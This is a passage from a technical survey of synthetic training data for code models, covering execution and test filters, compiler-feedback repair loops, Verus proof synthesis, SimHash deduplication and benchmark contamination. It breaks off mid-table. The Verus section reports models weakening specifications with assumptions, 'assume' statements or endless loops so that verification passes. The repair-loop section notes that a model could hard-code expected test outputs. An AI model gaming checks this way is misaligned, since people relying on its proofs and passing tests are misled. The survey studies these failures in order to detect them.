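The scores after training are slightly inflated, because the team tested each model after every pass through the data and reported the best result. Still, data written by a 15-billion-parameter model improved a model almost five times its size. The gains depend on the change of language. When the team fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on the original Python functions, its Python score stayed at about 15.

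Training on isolated functions may also make a model worse at problems that rely on surrounding code. On 14 new problems of this kind, the 15-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.6 to 42.9 in OCaml, though it rose from 28.4 to 41.3 in Racket.

### Whether a filter notices a translated benchmark

The scores in the table come from MultiPL-E, which is mostly HumanEval translated into other languages. To keep its tasks out of the training data, the team removed Python functions whose prompts exactly matched HumanEval or MBPP, and did so before translating anything. Matching is harder afterwards, as the gcd function shows in OCaml:

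```ocaml
let rec gcd a b =
  if b = 0 then a else gcd b (a mod b)
```

With tokens counted as before, this version and the recursive Python one share no run longer than two tokens, so an 8-gram or 10-gram rule applied to code would not match them. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.37, and their ROUGE-L is 0.55, lower than for the renamed Python copy.

Translating a benchmark task changes its English description much less than its code. MultiPL-E copies the description into a comment and replaces a few terms, such as "dictionary" with "association list" for OCaml. Comparing descriptions would therefore catch most translated benchmark tasks if the comparison tolerated small changes. MultiPL-T only checks for exact matches, so a lightly reworded HumanEval task could pass the check in Python and then enter the training data in all five languages.

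### Sending errors back to the model

MultiPL-T discards a failed translation and relies on another attempt being better. A repair loop, like the one in *VeriCoder*, instead returns the error to the model. In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) used such a loop to build training data for Julia, a language for scientific computing, and Ballerina, a language their employer, WSO2, created for online services. The "shift" is doing the retries once, during data preparation, instead of while a user waits.

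A model writes a solution, and a sandbox runs it on the task's tests. If the program doesn't compile or crashes, the model receives the error message. If it runs but gives wrong answers, the model receives one failed test, with the expected and actual output. The loop repeats until every test passes or the attempts run out, and only the final passing program enters the dataset.

In the paper's example, a Julia function for adding up a number's digits fails all four tests, and the second attempt passes. The paper attributes the failure to negative numbers and faulty arithmetic, but the first function works for positive numbers. The first function is named `sum_digits`, while the tests printed with the second attempt call `sum_of_digits`, which would explain why it failed every test. If so, the feedback led the model to fix the name as well as a real error.

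The loop also shows the model the expected output of each failed test, so after four rounds the model could pass a four-test suite by hard-coding the four results. Keeping some tests out of the feedback would expose this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

It is also unclear how much of the knowledge in the data came from the compiler. In the paper's algorithm, the small model, Qwen3-8B, corrects its own programs, but the experimental setup lists Claude Code and a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model as writing the solutions. Fine-tuning on those solutions would also pass on what the stronger models already knew about Julia.

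The team then fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on fewer than 1,000 verified programs per language, followed by reinforcement learning on about 500 problems. The reward depends mainly on the share of tests passed, with a smaller part for compiling. As in *CCrepairBench*, the model learns by comparing the rewards of eight answers to each problem. The team ignores any group in which no answer gets the full reward.

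This is why difficulty matters. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

The chance is 8% for p = 0.01, 34% for p = 0.05 and 99% for p = 0.5, and it falls again as problems become too easy. Samaraweera and colleagues chose problems by their Elo rating, the difficulty score used on Codeforces. They found the rating at which the model's reward began to drop and took problems from there to 400 points higher. These were fairly easy problems, rated 1,300 or less.

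The table shows pass@1 in percent on MultiPL-E and on a version of LiveCodeBench that accepts any language.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Julia, MultiPL-E | Julia, LiveCodeBench | Ballerina, MultiPL-E | Ballerina, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.9 | 18.8 | 56.0 | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 68.6 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 25.0 |

The paper's Julia results are inconsistent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. One passage gives MultiPL-E scores of 28.3 for the untrained model and 63.5 for the fully trained model, which conflict with figures elsewhere in the paper. In Ballerina, reinforcement learning improved the contest score, but the model solved about ten fewer of the 159 simpler problems.

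During fine-tuning, the model learned to write valid Julia much faster than it learned to solve problems in it. Compile errors fell from 45.9% of answers to 0.6%. Of that 45-point drop, about 14 points became correct answers, 6 became crashes and 25 became wrong outputs.

In the main ablation, the team replaced the selected problems with 500 from the full range of difficulty, and the Julia score fell from 68.6 to 52.2. Fine-tuning alone scored 57.9, so reinforcement learning on badly chosen problems seems to have made the model worse, although the paper reports only one score for each version. The paper also concludes that compiler feedback is essential for good fine-tuning data, but it includes no experiment that uses training data made without that feedback.

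The paper reports no comparison between its training tasks and MultiPL-E. The fine-tuning tasks came from Stanford Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and some of them, such as adding up digits, resemble HumanEval exercises. No step in the pipeline would detect a HumanEval task rewritten in Julia. The LiveCodeBench results are better evidence, because those problems appeared after Qwen3-8B's original training data ended. However, this timing protects only against contamination from the original data, and the paper gives no dates for the added Codeforces problems.

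### A language that models could not write

FORM is a language that particle physicists use to manipulate very long algebraic expressions. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, tested models of up to 756 billion parameters without giving them documentation. None wrote a valid program on a set of 100 tasks, and those tested on 44 tutorial tasks did no better. Three of the largest models did better on a third set, which had self-contained problems, solving between 7 and 9 of the 22 tasks with a definite answer.

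To create training data, DeepSeek-V4 Flash wrote about 10,000 programs, and FORM ran each one. When a program failed, the model received the error message and tried to repair the code. The pipeline rejected programs with trivial outputs such as 0, and a second model, given a list of real FORM functions and common mistakes, judged whether each program followed its instruction. After deduplication, 2,465 examples remained. Adding programs based on the manual and a tutorial, as well as questions and answers about the language, brought the total to 4,633.

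FORM, acting as the checker, rejected invented commands however plausible they looked, so the accepted programs contained facts about the language that were missing from the models' training. But running a program shows only that it is valid. In one example from the fine-tuned model, a loop should add up the powers of x from x to x^5 but prints only x^5, because FORM replaces the expression on each pass unless the program contains a sorting command between passes. The program runs and its output isn't trivial, so only the judging model could have kept such a program out of the training data.

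Here too, many more programs ran than matched the reference answer. Without documentation, Chargeishvili's fine-tuned Qwen3-8B wrote programs that ran for 83 of the 100 tasks. The best larger model managed 65 with documentation. On the 89 tasks with a checkable result, the small model matched the reference answer only 16 times and the best larger models 5 times. An answer counted as a match if FORM subtracted it from the reference and got zero. Many instructions left details open, so some of the mismatches were reasonable answers. On the tutorial tasks, which were better specified, 19 of the small model's 44 programs ran, but only 6 of the 41 with a checkable result were right.

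The checker also influenced which tasks entered the data. A version of the model trained only on computations with one fixed answer, which are the easiest to verify, wrote programs that ran for just 29 of the 100 tasks.

Chargeishvili separated test tasks from training tasks only by removing identical instructions. The 100 test tasks came from the same family of pipelines as the training data, so near-copies are likely, and Chargeishvili acknowledges that the model may have learned patterns specific to the pipeline. Forty-three training programs came from the same tutorial as the tutorial tasks, which the paper describes as completely independent of the training pipeline. Contamination through translated tasks is a smaller risk because there was no earlier FORM benchmark to copy, but exact matching would miss a task adapted from another algebra system.

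### Generating programs with proofs

Verus is a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. A programmer writes a specification of what a function requires of its inputs and ensures about its result. Verus then tries to prove that the code always meets the specification, often using hints in the code. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) counts only eight open-source systems verified this way, totaling under 200,000 lines, and introduces VeruSyn, a pipeline for generating more verified code.

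The team began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on about 10,000 verified programs from an earlier project. They gave it the start of a prompt that normally ends with a program to prove, and the model invented the program, its specification and its proof. Experts also wrote about 1,000 seed programs illustrating features from the Verus tutorial, and the model wrote thousands of variations on each. After removing near-copies, the team ran Verus on the rest and gave the model one attempt to repair each rejected program. They then trained a new generator on the results and repeated the process.

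| Programs, in millions | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 8.4 | 34.8 | 43.2 |
| Left after removing near-copies | 5.8 | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| Verified | 1.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Verified by a newer version of Verus | 1.1 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

Two-thirds of the generated programs were near-copies. When the model invented programs freely, the team measured repetition after every 500 programs and stopped once 95% of the latest batch repeated earlier ones.

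### How SimHash finds near-copies

VeruSyn detects near-copies with SimHash, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints. In its usual form, it hashes each feature of a text, such as a token, to a row of bits. At every position, a 1 adds one to a total and a 0 subtracts one. The fingerprint has a 1 wherever the total is positive. Here is the calculation for three tokens with four-bit hashes:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
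|---|---|---|---|---|
| `while` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `gcd` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `return` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Fingerprint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing `return` with a token whose hash is 1101 changes the totals to +3, −1, −1 and +3. The new fingerprint is 1001, which differs from the old one in one bit. With an ordinary hash of the whole text, the same edit would typically change about half the bits.

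The share of bits that differ is roughly θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two texts' lists of feature counts. If a developer uses 64 bits and allows three to differ, the angle is about 8°, or a cosine of 0.99. To avoid comparing every pair, the developer can split each fingerprint into four 16-bit blocks, much like the bands used with MinHash. Two fingerprints that differ in at most three bits must match exactly in at least one block.

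Renaming variables can hide duplicates from a SimHash based on tokens, as it does from other token measures. The VeruSyn paper doesn't state which features it used or how many bits could differ, so the filter's strictness is unknown. The remaining 6.9 million programs may still be repetitive. Accuracy on a benchmark of small proofs largely levelled off after the model trained on 5 to 10% of them.

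### Proofs of weak specifications

As with `sum_first`, a proof guarantees only what the specification states. This function is supposed to return the larger of two numbers:

```rust
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> (m: i32)
    ensures m >= a, m >= b,
{
    i32::MAX
}
```

A function meant to return the larger of `a` and `b` can pass verification by always returning the largest number the type can hold, if its specification only requires a result at least as large as both. Given 3 and 5, it returns 2,147,483,647, and the proof succeeds. The specification should also require the result to equal `a` or `b`. A specification of `ensures true` is weaker still, and almost any code would satisfy it.

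The VeruSyn team found that models also weakened specifications they had been given. In one case, a model turned the results it had to prove into assumptions about the input. Others added an `assume` statement, which Verus accepts without proof, or put an endless loop before the end of the function. The loop passes the check because any claim about a point the program never reaches counts as proved. The team now compares each function's specification before and after the model's work and rejects added assumptions. Newer versions of Verus require evidence that loops end.

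These rules protect an existing specification but don't test whether it was good. If the model also writes the specification, the faulty `max` function would pass. The paper describes no check for this beyond prompts that ask for programs without trivial logic. The damage is probably limited, because the final model learns to prove specifications that people give it, and a weak specification just gives it an easier proof to learn from. A model trained to write specifications, however, would learn to write weak ones.

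In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained such models for the proof language Lean and tested the specifications directly. Each specification has a runnable version, and the team checks that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. For `max`, testing the inputs 3 and 5 with the output 9 would reveal the gap. On 300 held-out problems, a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%.

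Expert review still found mistakes in 21 of those 300 problems, all of which had passed the tests and LLM judges. It confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications written by the trained models. Wang and colleagues split training and test data by problem. This guards well against translated benchmarks, since a problem stays the same in any language, but it depends on recognising the problem when its wording changes.

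### What the proofs taught

The VeruSyn team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 6.9 million programs and 4,557 examples taken from records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working through proofs with Verus's feedback. The table shows the share of tasks solved within 100 attempts. Allowing that many attempts is reasonable because Verus can identify a valid proof among them.

| Model and training data | Proofs from real systems | Small programs |
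|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen, verified programs only | 15% | 79% |
| Qwen, Claude's records only | 35% | 47% |
| Qwen, both | 39% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 72% |

Training on the millions of verified programs prepared the model very well for small proofs but added little on real systems, where a few thousand records of a stronger model's work helped far more. The trained model cost $0.17 per system task to run, compared with $8.04 for Claude.

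The training data is more clearly separated from the system tests than from the benchmark of small programs. Some of Claude's records came from three software systems in the system benchmark, so the team excluded all 289 tasks from those systems and tested on 560 tasks from six others. Of the 150 small-program tasks, 23 are examples from the Verus tutorial, whose chapters appeared in the generation prompts. Another 78 are MBPP tasks that had already been translated into Dafny, another verification language, and then into Rust. The team used SimHash only to compare the generated programs with one another, and the paper reports no comparison with this benchmark, so a Rust version of an MBPP task could have entered the training data unnoticed. Any such overlap would also affect models trained on the released dataset, such as the C-to-Rust translator in *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code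 Translation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

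## Contest problems and the cost of keeping only passing solutions

Programming contest problems are precisely stated and often come with tests. A developer can therefore have a model solve them, run every solution, and train only on those that pass. In 2025, a team at Nvidia found that a model trained this way did worse than one trained on solutions that had failed.

### Training on solutions that failed

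*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to generate 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 contest questions. The model wrote out its reasoning before each program. The team checked the solutions' syntax but kept those that failed tests.

To measure what an execution filter would have done, they ran the 445,618 solutions to problems from CodeContests, which includes tests, on up to 50 tests per problem. About a third of the solutions passed them all. They then fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of the data. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

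| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Solutions that passed every test | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Solutions that failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on failing solutions solved about 15 more of the 279 problems than the one trained on passing solutions. On CodeContests, the two models performed almost equally well.

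These datasets differ in size and difficulty as well as correctness. The full set is three times as large as the others, and in the team's other experiments the score was still rising when they ran out of data. The sets of passing and failing solutions are equal in size, but the failing solutions are for harder problems. DeepSeek-R1's results on LiveCodeBench show how far a filter can shift the mix of difficulty levels. Suppose a dataset starts with equal numbers of solutions to easy, medium and hard problems, and the model succeeds at each level as often as it does on that benchmark.

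| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's success rate | 98.5% | 79.8% | 37.4% |
| Share of all solutions | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of passing solutions | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Share of failing solutions | 2% | 24% | 74% |

The CodeContests solutions passed less often than this, so the real shares will differ, but the shift is in the same direction. The passing solutions probably also cover fewer distinct problems, because DeepSeek-R1 may never solve some of them. That would matter because Ahmad and colleagues got their largest gains by adding new, varied and difficult questions. The *X-Coder* team similarly found that, with 64,000 training examples, one solution to each of 64,000 tasks worked better than four solutions to each of 16,000, which worked better than eight to each of 8,000.

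A failing solution may contain plenty of sound reasoning before the mistake. Ahmad and colleagues compared the reasoning behind passing and failing solutions to the same problems. The reasoning behind passing solutions more often included checking the work and splitting the problem into smaller goals. Four other habits, including backtracking and trying new ideas, were about equally common in both.

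### How model-written tests go wrong

Most generated tasks don't come with tests, so a model has to write those too. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (Abed, Lukic and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline, in which a model writes three solutions to each task, each with its own tests. The pipeline keeps the first solution that passes its tests and discards the task if none does. A task survives 99.9% of the time if each attempt has a 90% chance of passing, but only 49% of the time if that chance is 20%, so this filter also removes mostly hard tasks.

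Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, studied such filters at the AI company Cohere. They describe them with a single formula. For a problem p with a set of tests T, let V(s) be the share of the tests that a candidate solution s passes. The training set is then

D = all pairs (p, s) for which V(s) ≥ τ

where τ is the pass threshold. Most developers set τ = 1, so a solution has to pass every test. Gureja and colleagues argue that this limits the training data to what the test-writing model can verify, and they call the limit a "verification ceiling".

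A small example shows how the threshold and the tests interact. The task is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing run of neighbouring numbers in a list. A model writes these five tests:

| Input | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 3 |
| [5] | 1 |
| [ ] | 0 |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 |
| [2, 2, 3] | 3 |

The last expected answer is wrong. Since 2 is not greater than 2, the longest strictly increasing run is [2, 3], which has length 2. Suppose the model adds five correct tests: [4, 3, 2, 1] should give 1, [1, 2, 1, 2, 3] should give 3, [7, 7] should give 1, [1, 3, 2, 4] should give 2, and [5, 6, 1] should give 2. Three candidate solutions score as follows.

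| Candidate solution | Share of 5 tests passed | Share of 10 tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Counts equal neighbours as increasing | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Returns the length of the whole list | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With five tests and τ = 1, the filter rejects the correct solution and keeps one based on the same misreading of the task as the faulty test. If τ is lowered to 0.8, the filter also keeps the correct solution and the useless one that returns the length of the list. With ten tests and τ = 0.8, it keeps the correct solution and rejects the useless one, but still keeps the one based on the misreading. With ten tests and τ = 1, it rejects every solution.

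Errors like these are common. Gureja and colleagues had programming experts review the tests for 300 Python samples, 200 that had passed their model-written tests and 100 that had failed. They judged 21% of the test suites correct and complete, 53.6% correct but missing cases, and about a quarter wrong. Junior experts also wrote their own tests, and 49% of the rejected solutions passed them.

Fewer than half of the rejected solutions may have been right, because the junior experts' tests may also have missed errors. Senior experts then reviewed and extended those tests, and the verdicts from the two levels of expert largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa between the model-written tests and the expert tests was only 0.07, barely better than chance. The model had written its tests from the problem description alone,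 the simplest method the team tried.

### Better tests, more tests and looser thresholds

Gureja and colleagues then measured how the choice of tests affects the trained model. In most of their experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 filtered examples, always mixed with the same 70,000 examples of public contest code, and averaged the results over three training runs. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, some of which cover C++, Java and JavaScript as well as Python.

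They compared three ways of asking a model for tests:

- **Minimal:** The model sees only the problem description.
- **Structured:** The model also sees a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and writes new tests for edge cases and untested parts of the code.
- **Contrastive:** The model sees several candidate solutions and writes tests that at least one of them fails.

With τ = 1, the model trained on data filtered by structured tests scored 3 points higher than the one trained on data filtered by minimal tests. Contrastive tests added one more point. The training sets were all the same size, so the gain came from which examples the tests selected.

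Adding more tests of the same kind worked less well. Going from one test per problem to two raised the score by 3 points, but the score fell with three or four. As the number of tests grew, an LLM judge rated fewer of the surviving problems as hard.

Wrong tests can explain this. If each test has probability e of being wrong, and a correct solution fails every wrong test, then a correct solution survives k independent tests with probability (1 − e)^k. Suppose 5% of the tests a model writes for easy problems are wrong, compared with 25% for hard problems, and half of the correct solutions are to hard problems. Hard problems then make up 44% of the surviving correct solutions after one test, but only 28% after four. Each extra test removes some wrong solutions, but also some correct solutions to hard problems.

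In a separate experiment, Gureja and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty itself. They trained one model on 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems, and another on 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy problems. They lowered τ to 0.6 to have enough hard examples. The model trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher on average.

Lowering the threshold τ from 1 to between 0.6 and 0.8 also produced better models in most of the four programming languages, with the number of training examples held constant. But the benefit depended on the tests, as in the example above. On LBPP, a benchmark of fairly difficult hand-written problems, lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 reduced the score by half a point with minimal tests and raised it by a point with structured ones. These differences are small but in the expected direction.

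The team also tried filtering without running any code. GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed several attempts at each problem and picked one it judged correct. Models trained on these picks scored about as well as those trained on examples selected by structured tests, even though only a third of either judge's picks matched the tests' selections. Very different selections can therefore be about equally useful, and passing a particular set of tests is only one sign of a good training example.

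### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

None of these results separates the effect of correct solutions from the effect of the problem mix. Gureja and colleagues therefore built two datasets of about 41,000 examples each from the same problems. One paired each problem with a solution that did well on the tests, and the other with a solution that did badly. The average pass rates were 85% and 5%. Training on the better solutions raised the score by 3 points.

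Correct solutions make better training data when the problems are the same, but a filter that can change the mix of problems replaces hard ones with easy ones. In the Cohere experiments, a shift towards easy problems lowered scores by 6 points, while wrong solutions lowered them by 3. This helps explain Nvidia's result with *OpenCodeReasoning*, where the failing solutions belonged to harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, the benefit of training on harder problems outweighed the harm from wrong solutions.

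The explanation is plausible but not proven. The two teams used different models and data, and Ahmad and colleagues report no comparison between passing and failing solutions to the same problems. The Cohere comparison also leaves out problems that the teacher model always or never solved, because each problem needed one good and one bad solution. Its better solutions still failed 15% of their tests on average, so the comparison shows that mostly correct code is better than mostly wrong code, but not that τ should be 1.

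A developer can avoid much of the shift by choosing the best available solution to each problem instead of keeping every solution above a fixed threshold. A quota for each difficulty level would have a similar effect.

### Filtering answers without running them

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for mathematics, code and science, and found no answer filter that clearly improved on keeping every answer. Gureja and colleagues cite this as evidence that filtering with model-written unit tests doesn't help, but none of the filters that Guha and colleagues list for code answers in these experiments ran tests. The filters included asking GPT-4o-mini whether an answer was correct, asking it which answers agreed with the majority, keeping the longest or shortest answers, and using a simple text classifier. An earlier dataset from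 the same project did use unit tests.

For each filter, the team started with 63,200 answers, selected 31,600 and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The classifier was the best filter for code, but the model trained on all 63,200 answers did about as well. That model had twice as much data, which partly explains the result, but the filters weren't good enough to make up for the examples they removed. For mathematics, the team also reports results for a random selection of the same size. The model trained on that selection scored 64.8 on mathematics benchmarks, while the model trained on answers approved by GPT-4o-mini scored 61.4.

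For code, the best way to select questions was to keep those GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, which improved results by an average of 6% over random selection. This fits the Cohere finding about hard problems.

A comparison of two teacher models also suggests that the more accurate teacher doesn't always produce better students. DeepSeek-R1 scores 9 points higher than the smaller model QwQ-32B on CodeElo, a benchmark of contest problems. But students trained on QwQ-32B's answers to code questions averaged 29.5 on code benchmarks, against 27.2 for those trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

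### Checking the tests and the solutions together

In the *X-Coder* pipeline, models write the tasks, the solutions and the tests, so none of them is known to be correct at the start. The team uses the solutions to check the tests, then uses the tests to choose a solution.

1. **Write inputs.** A model writes a range of test inputs for each task, without the expected answers.
2. **Vote.** The team runs several candidate solutions, typically eight, on each input and takes the most common output as the expected answer.
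3. **Choose.** They score each solution on half of the tests, giving more weight to larger inputs, and pick the best.
4. **Confirm.** They check that this solution also does best on the other half, and discard the task if it doesn't.

The team tested the vote on 500 real contest problems with known answers. With eight solutions, 94.7% of the expected outputs were correct. Voting fails when most solutions make the same mistake. If five of eight candidates in the earlier example counted equal neighbours as increasing, the expected answer for [7, 7] would become 2, and the correct solutions would fail. Mixing solutions from different models reduces this risk. In a separate test with four solutions per problem, the expected outputs were correct 2.6 percentage points more often when two solutions came from each of two models than when all four came from one.

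The way a model produces test inputs also affects how often correct solutions pass. Known correct solutions to real contest problems passed 77.4% of the time when the model wrote the inputs directly, and 87.9% when it wrote a program that generated them with a library made for programming contests.

With 64,000 examples, training on verified solutions gave a LiveCodeBench score of 53.4, against 47.0 for unverified ones. This is a larger gain than Gureja and colleagues found with fixed problems. The result probably differs from Nvidia's because the pipeline picks one solution per task, so a hard task can stay in the dataset as long as one candidate does well. Part of the gain may come from removing badly written tasks, if the unverified set still contained them. Checking the full dataset of 200,000 examples required 1.6 million candidate solutions and about 24 million program runs.

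The checks still leave errors. In a manual review of 150 tasks, 90% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct solution, and the same share had correct expected test outputs. Almost all of the wrong outputs came from tasks that asked for a function without saying how to read input or print results, and whose tests expected empty output. The team added a rule to remove such tasks.

They also discarded the 36.9% of tasks for which GPT-5 failed every test, reasoning that such a capable model would fail completely only if the task was flawed. This filter makes sense for broken tasks, but it also removes tasks that are too hard for GPT-5 and hard tasks for which the vote produced wrong answers. The effect on the mix of difficulty may be small here, because a rough classifier rated about 90% of a sample of the generated tasks as difficult, between 2,400 and 2,600 on the Codeforces scale.

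### Later experiments

Filtering mostly helped in experiments from 2026, although none repeated the Nvidia comparison. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a way of fine-tuning a model to write varied solutions, so that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Removing incorrect solutions before the second stage of training raised the single-attempt score on all three benchmarks, despite shrinking the training set. It hardly changed the share of tasks the model could solve with many attempts, so a developer who plans to generate many answers and test them may gain little from this kind of filter. Each version had only one training run.

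*3DCodeFactory* (2026) used a list of quality criteria for agents that write code for 3D scenes as its filter. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 70.1 after training on filtered examples and 63.9 after training on a random unfiltered sample. By human reviewers' judgment, 87% of the examples that the filter rejected were defective, and it caught 91% of the defective ones. The filter had much lower error rates than the model-written tests in the Cohere review, which may be one reason it helped so much.

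Filtering also helped when a model had to learn an unfamiliar codebase. In *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026), leaving out the filter on generated problems and answers lowered pass@1 by 7.0% and 16.1% on two codebases, and by 1.9% and 2.5% on two others. Without the filter, the training data included answers that used the project's functions incorrectly, which teach the model false information about the codebase it is supposed to learn. A wrong solution to a contest problem, by contrast, usually still contains valid Python and a reasonable idea.

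Some developers now select for difficulty directly. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses only problems that another model solves some of the time for reinforcement learning. It then keeps only the harder remaining problems from one of its two source datasets.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names telling hard problems from broken ones as one of the main challenges in preparing contest tasks. Its team ran reference solutions to check that the tests worked. At the start of training, the model reliably solved only about 10% of the tasks, but by the end it solved about 70%. Most of the tasks it failed at first were therefore sound, and a filter that kept only tasks the model could already solve would have discarded them.

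### Overlap with contest benchmarks

Each team checked whether its problems also appeared in benchmarks, but some checks were much more thorough than others. Abed and colleagues compared exact hashes of their tasks with those of HumanEval and MBPP tasks and found no overlap, which rules out only identical copies. They used embeddings and an LLM judge to find duplicates within their own dataset, and the same method would have been a much better check against the benchmarks.

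Ahmad and colleagues used embeddings to check their dataset for benchmark questions. For each of their 28,904 questions, they found the most similar benchmark question and had two language models judge the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This flagged 90 questions. The team read them, decided that none was a paraphrase and removed nothing. The low cut-off and manual review make this a fairly careful check, although it considered only the closest benchmark question in each case. Within the dataset, they removed only exact duplicates. Given the overlap that Ruan and colleagues found between public contest collections, some problems probably still appear several times.

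*X-Coder* later compared the OpenCodeReasoning questions and its own generated tasks with two versions of LiveCodeBench. For each benchmark problem, it calculated the largest share of the problem's 13-token runs that occurred in any one training question. The highest share was 10% for OpenCodeReasoning and 7% for *X-Coder*'s tasks. The paper concludes that its tasks contain no near-duplicates of the benchmark problems. The low overlap rules out copies that keep most of the wording, but not thoroughly reworded ones. The highest cosine similarities were 0.90 for OpenCodeReasoning and 0.87 for *X-Coder*, and the paper doesn't describe anyone reading those pairs.

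Guha and colleagues, unusually, measured how many copies their filter misses. The filter removes a training question that shares a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark question. It also removes one if the longest sequence of characters they share, with gaps allowed as in ROUGE-L, is at least 75% as long as the longer text. The team tested it on 3,092 benchmark questions, some unchanged and others placed inside a longer text, reformatted or altered by replacing a few words, numbers or variable names. The filter missed only 12 of them and wrongly flagged 1.4% of 3,000 new questions. However, the team had adjusted the filter on these same questions, and the alterations left most of the original wording in place. The test therefore gives little indication of how well the filter catches questions rewritten from scratch.

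## Benchmark tasks found in public instruction sets

Instruction sets are datasets of tasks paired with answers. Many popular ones for code are public, so anyone can search them for benchmark tasks. Since 2023, several teams have found benchmark tasks that the datasets' own filters had missed, often reworded. It is less clear how much these tasks raised the scores of models trained on them, because most of the teams that removed them didn't test the effect of removing other examples instead.

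### Pruning the exercises behind phi-1

Microsoft's phi-1 attracted suspicion because it scored so well for its size. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 880,000 short Python exercises written by GPT-3.5. Its HumanEval score rose from 29% to 50.6%, while StarCoder, about twelve times as large, scored 41.5%. Each exercise described a function and asked for its code, as HumanEval problems do.

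The team first looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both an exercise and a HumanEval description. Four HumanEval tasks had such a run, and all four were false alarms. In one, the two texts defined the frequency of a number in the same words but required different calculations.

The phi-1 team then compared the programs themselves, using a fixed cut-off for the distance between embeddings and a minimum match between syntax trees. Lowering the minimum match from 0.95 to 0.8 raised the number of removed exercises from 42,500 to 354,000, or from 5% to 40% of the dataset. The team retrained phi-1 after each removal. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval tasks solved before and after, separating tasks that had a close match in the original exercises from those that did not.

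| Required match | Tasks with a close match | Score on these tasks | Score on the other tasks | Score on all 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 | 81.7 → 74.6 | 26.9 → 32.3 | 50.6 → 50.6 |
| 0.90 | 93 | 63.4 → 51.6 | 33.8 → 36.6 | 50.6 → 45.1 |
| 0.85 | 106 | 62.3 → 52.8 | 29.3 → 34.5 | 50.6 → 46.3 |
| 0.80 | 116 | 59.5 → 52.6 | 29.2 → 27.1 | 50.6 → 45.1 |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance, because even the most heavily pruned version beat StarCoder by what they call a large margin, which was 3.6 points, or six tasks. At a match threshold of 0.95, the original phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from the 71 tasks with a close match in its exercises, where it led by 24 points. It trailed by 2 points on the other 93.

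This doesn't prove that phi-1 had memorised answers. StarCoder never trained on these exercises, yet it also did much better on the 71 tasks than on the rest (57.7% against 29.0%), so they were probably easier or more common. Pruning also left phi-1 with fewer exercises to learn from, which may explain some of its fall from 50.6% to 45.1%. The team didn't test this by retraining it with the same number of exercises removed at random.

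The phi-1 team also had a separate group, with no access to the exercises, write 50 unusual problems, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Fine-tuning raised phi-1's grade from 37% to 52%, so some of what it learned from the exercises was general. StarCoder scored 51%. The paper describes phi-1 as significantly ahead on these problems too, but its lead over StarCoder was only one point, compared with 17 points on HumanEval.

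### Training on reworded copies of HumanEval

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much training on copies of benchmark tasks that a filter misses could raise a model's score. They had a language model rewrite the tasks with different names, coding style and implementation, and repeat the rewrite if a standard check such as n-gram overlap still caught it. They also translated HumanEval into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java, then fine-tuned CodeLlama on the rewritten and translated tasks. The table shows pass@1 on the original Python tasks.

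| Training of CodeLlama | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9 | 36.0 |
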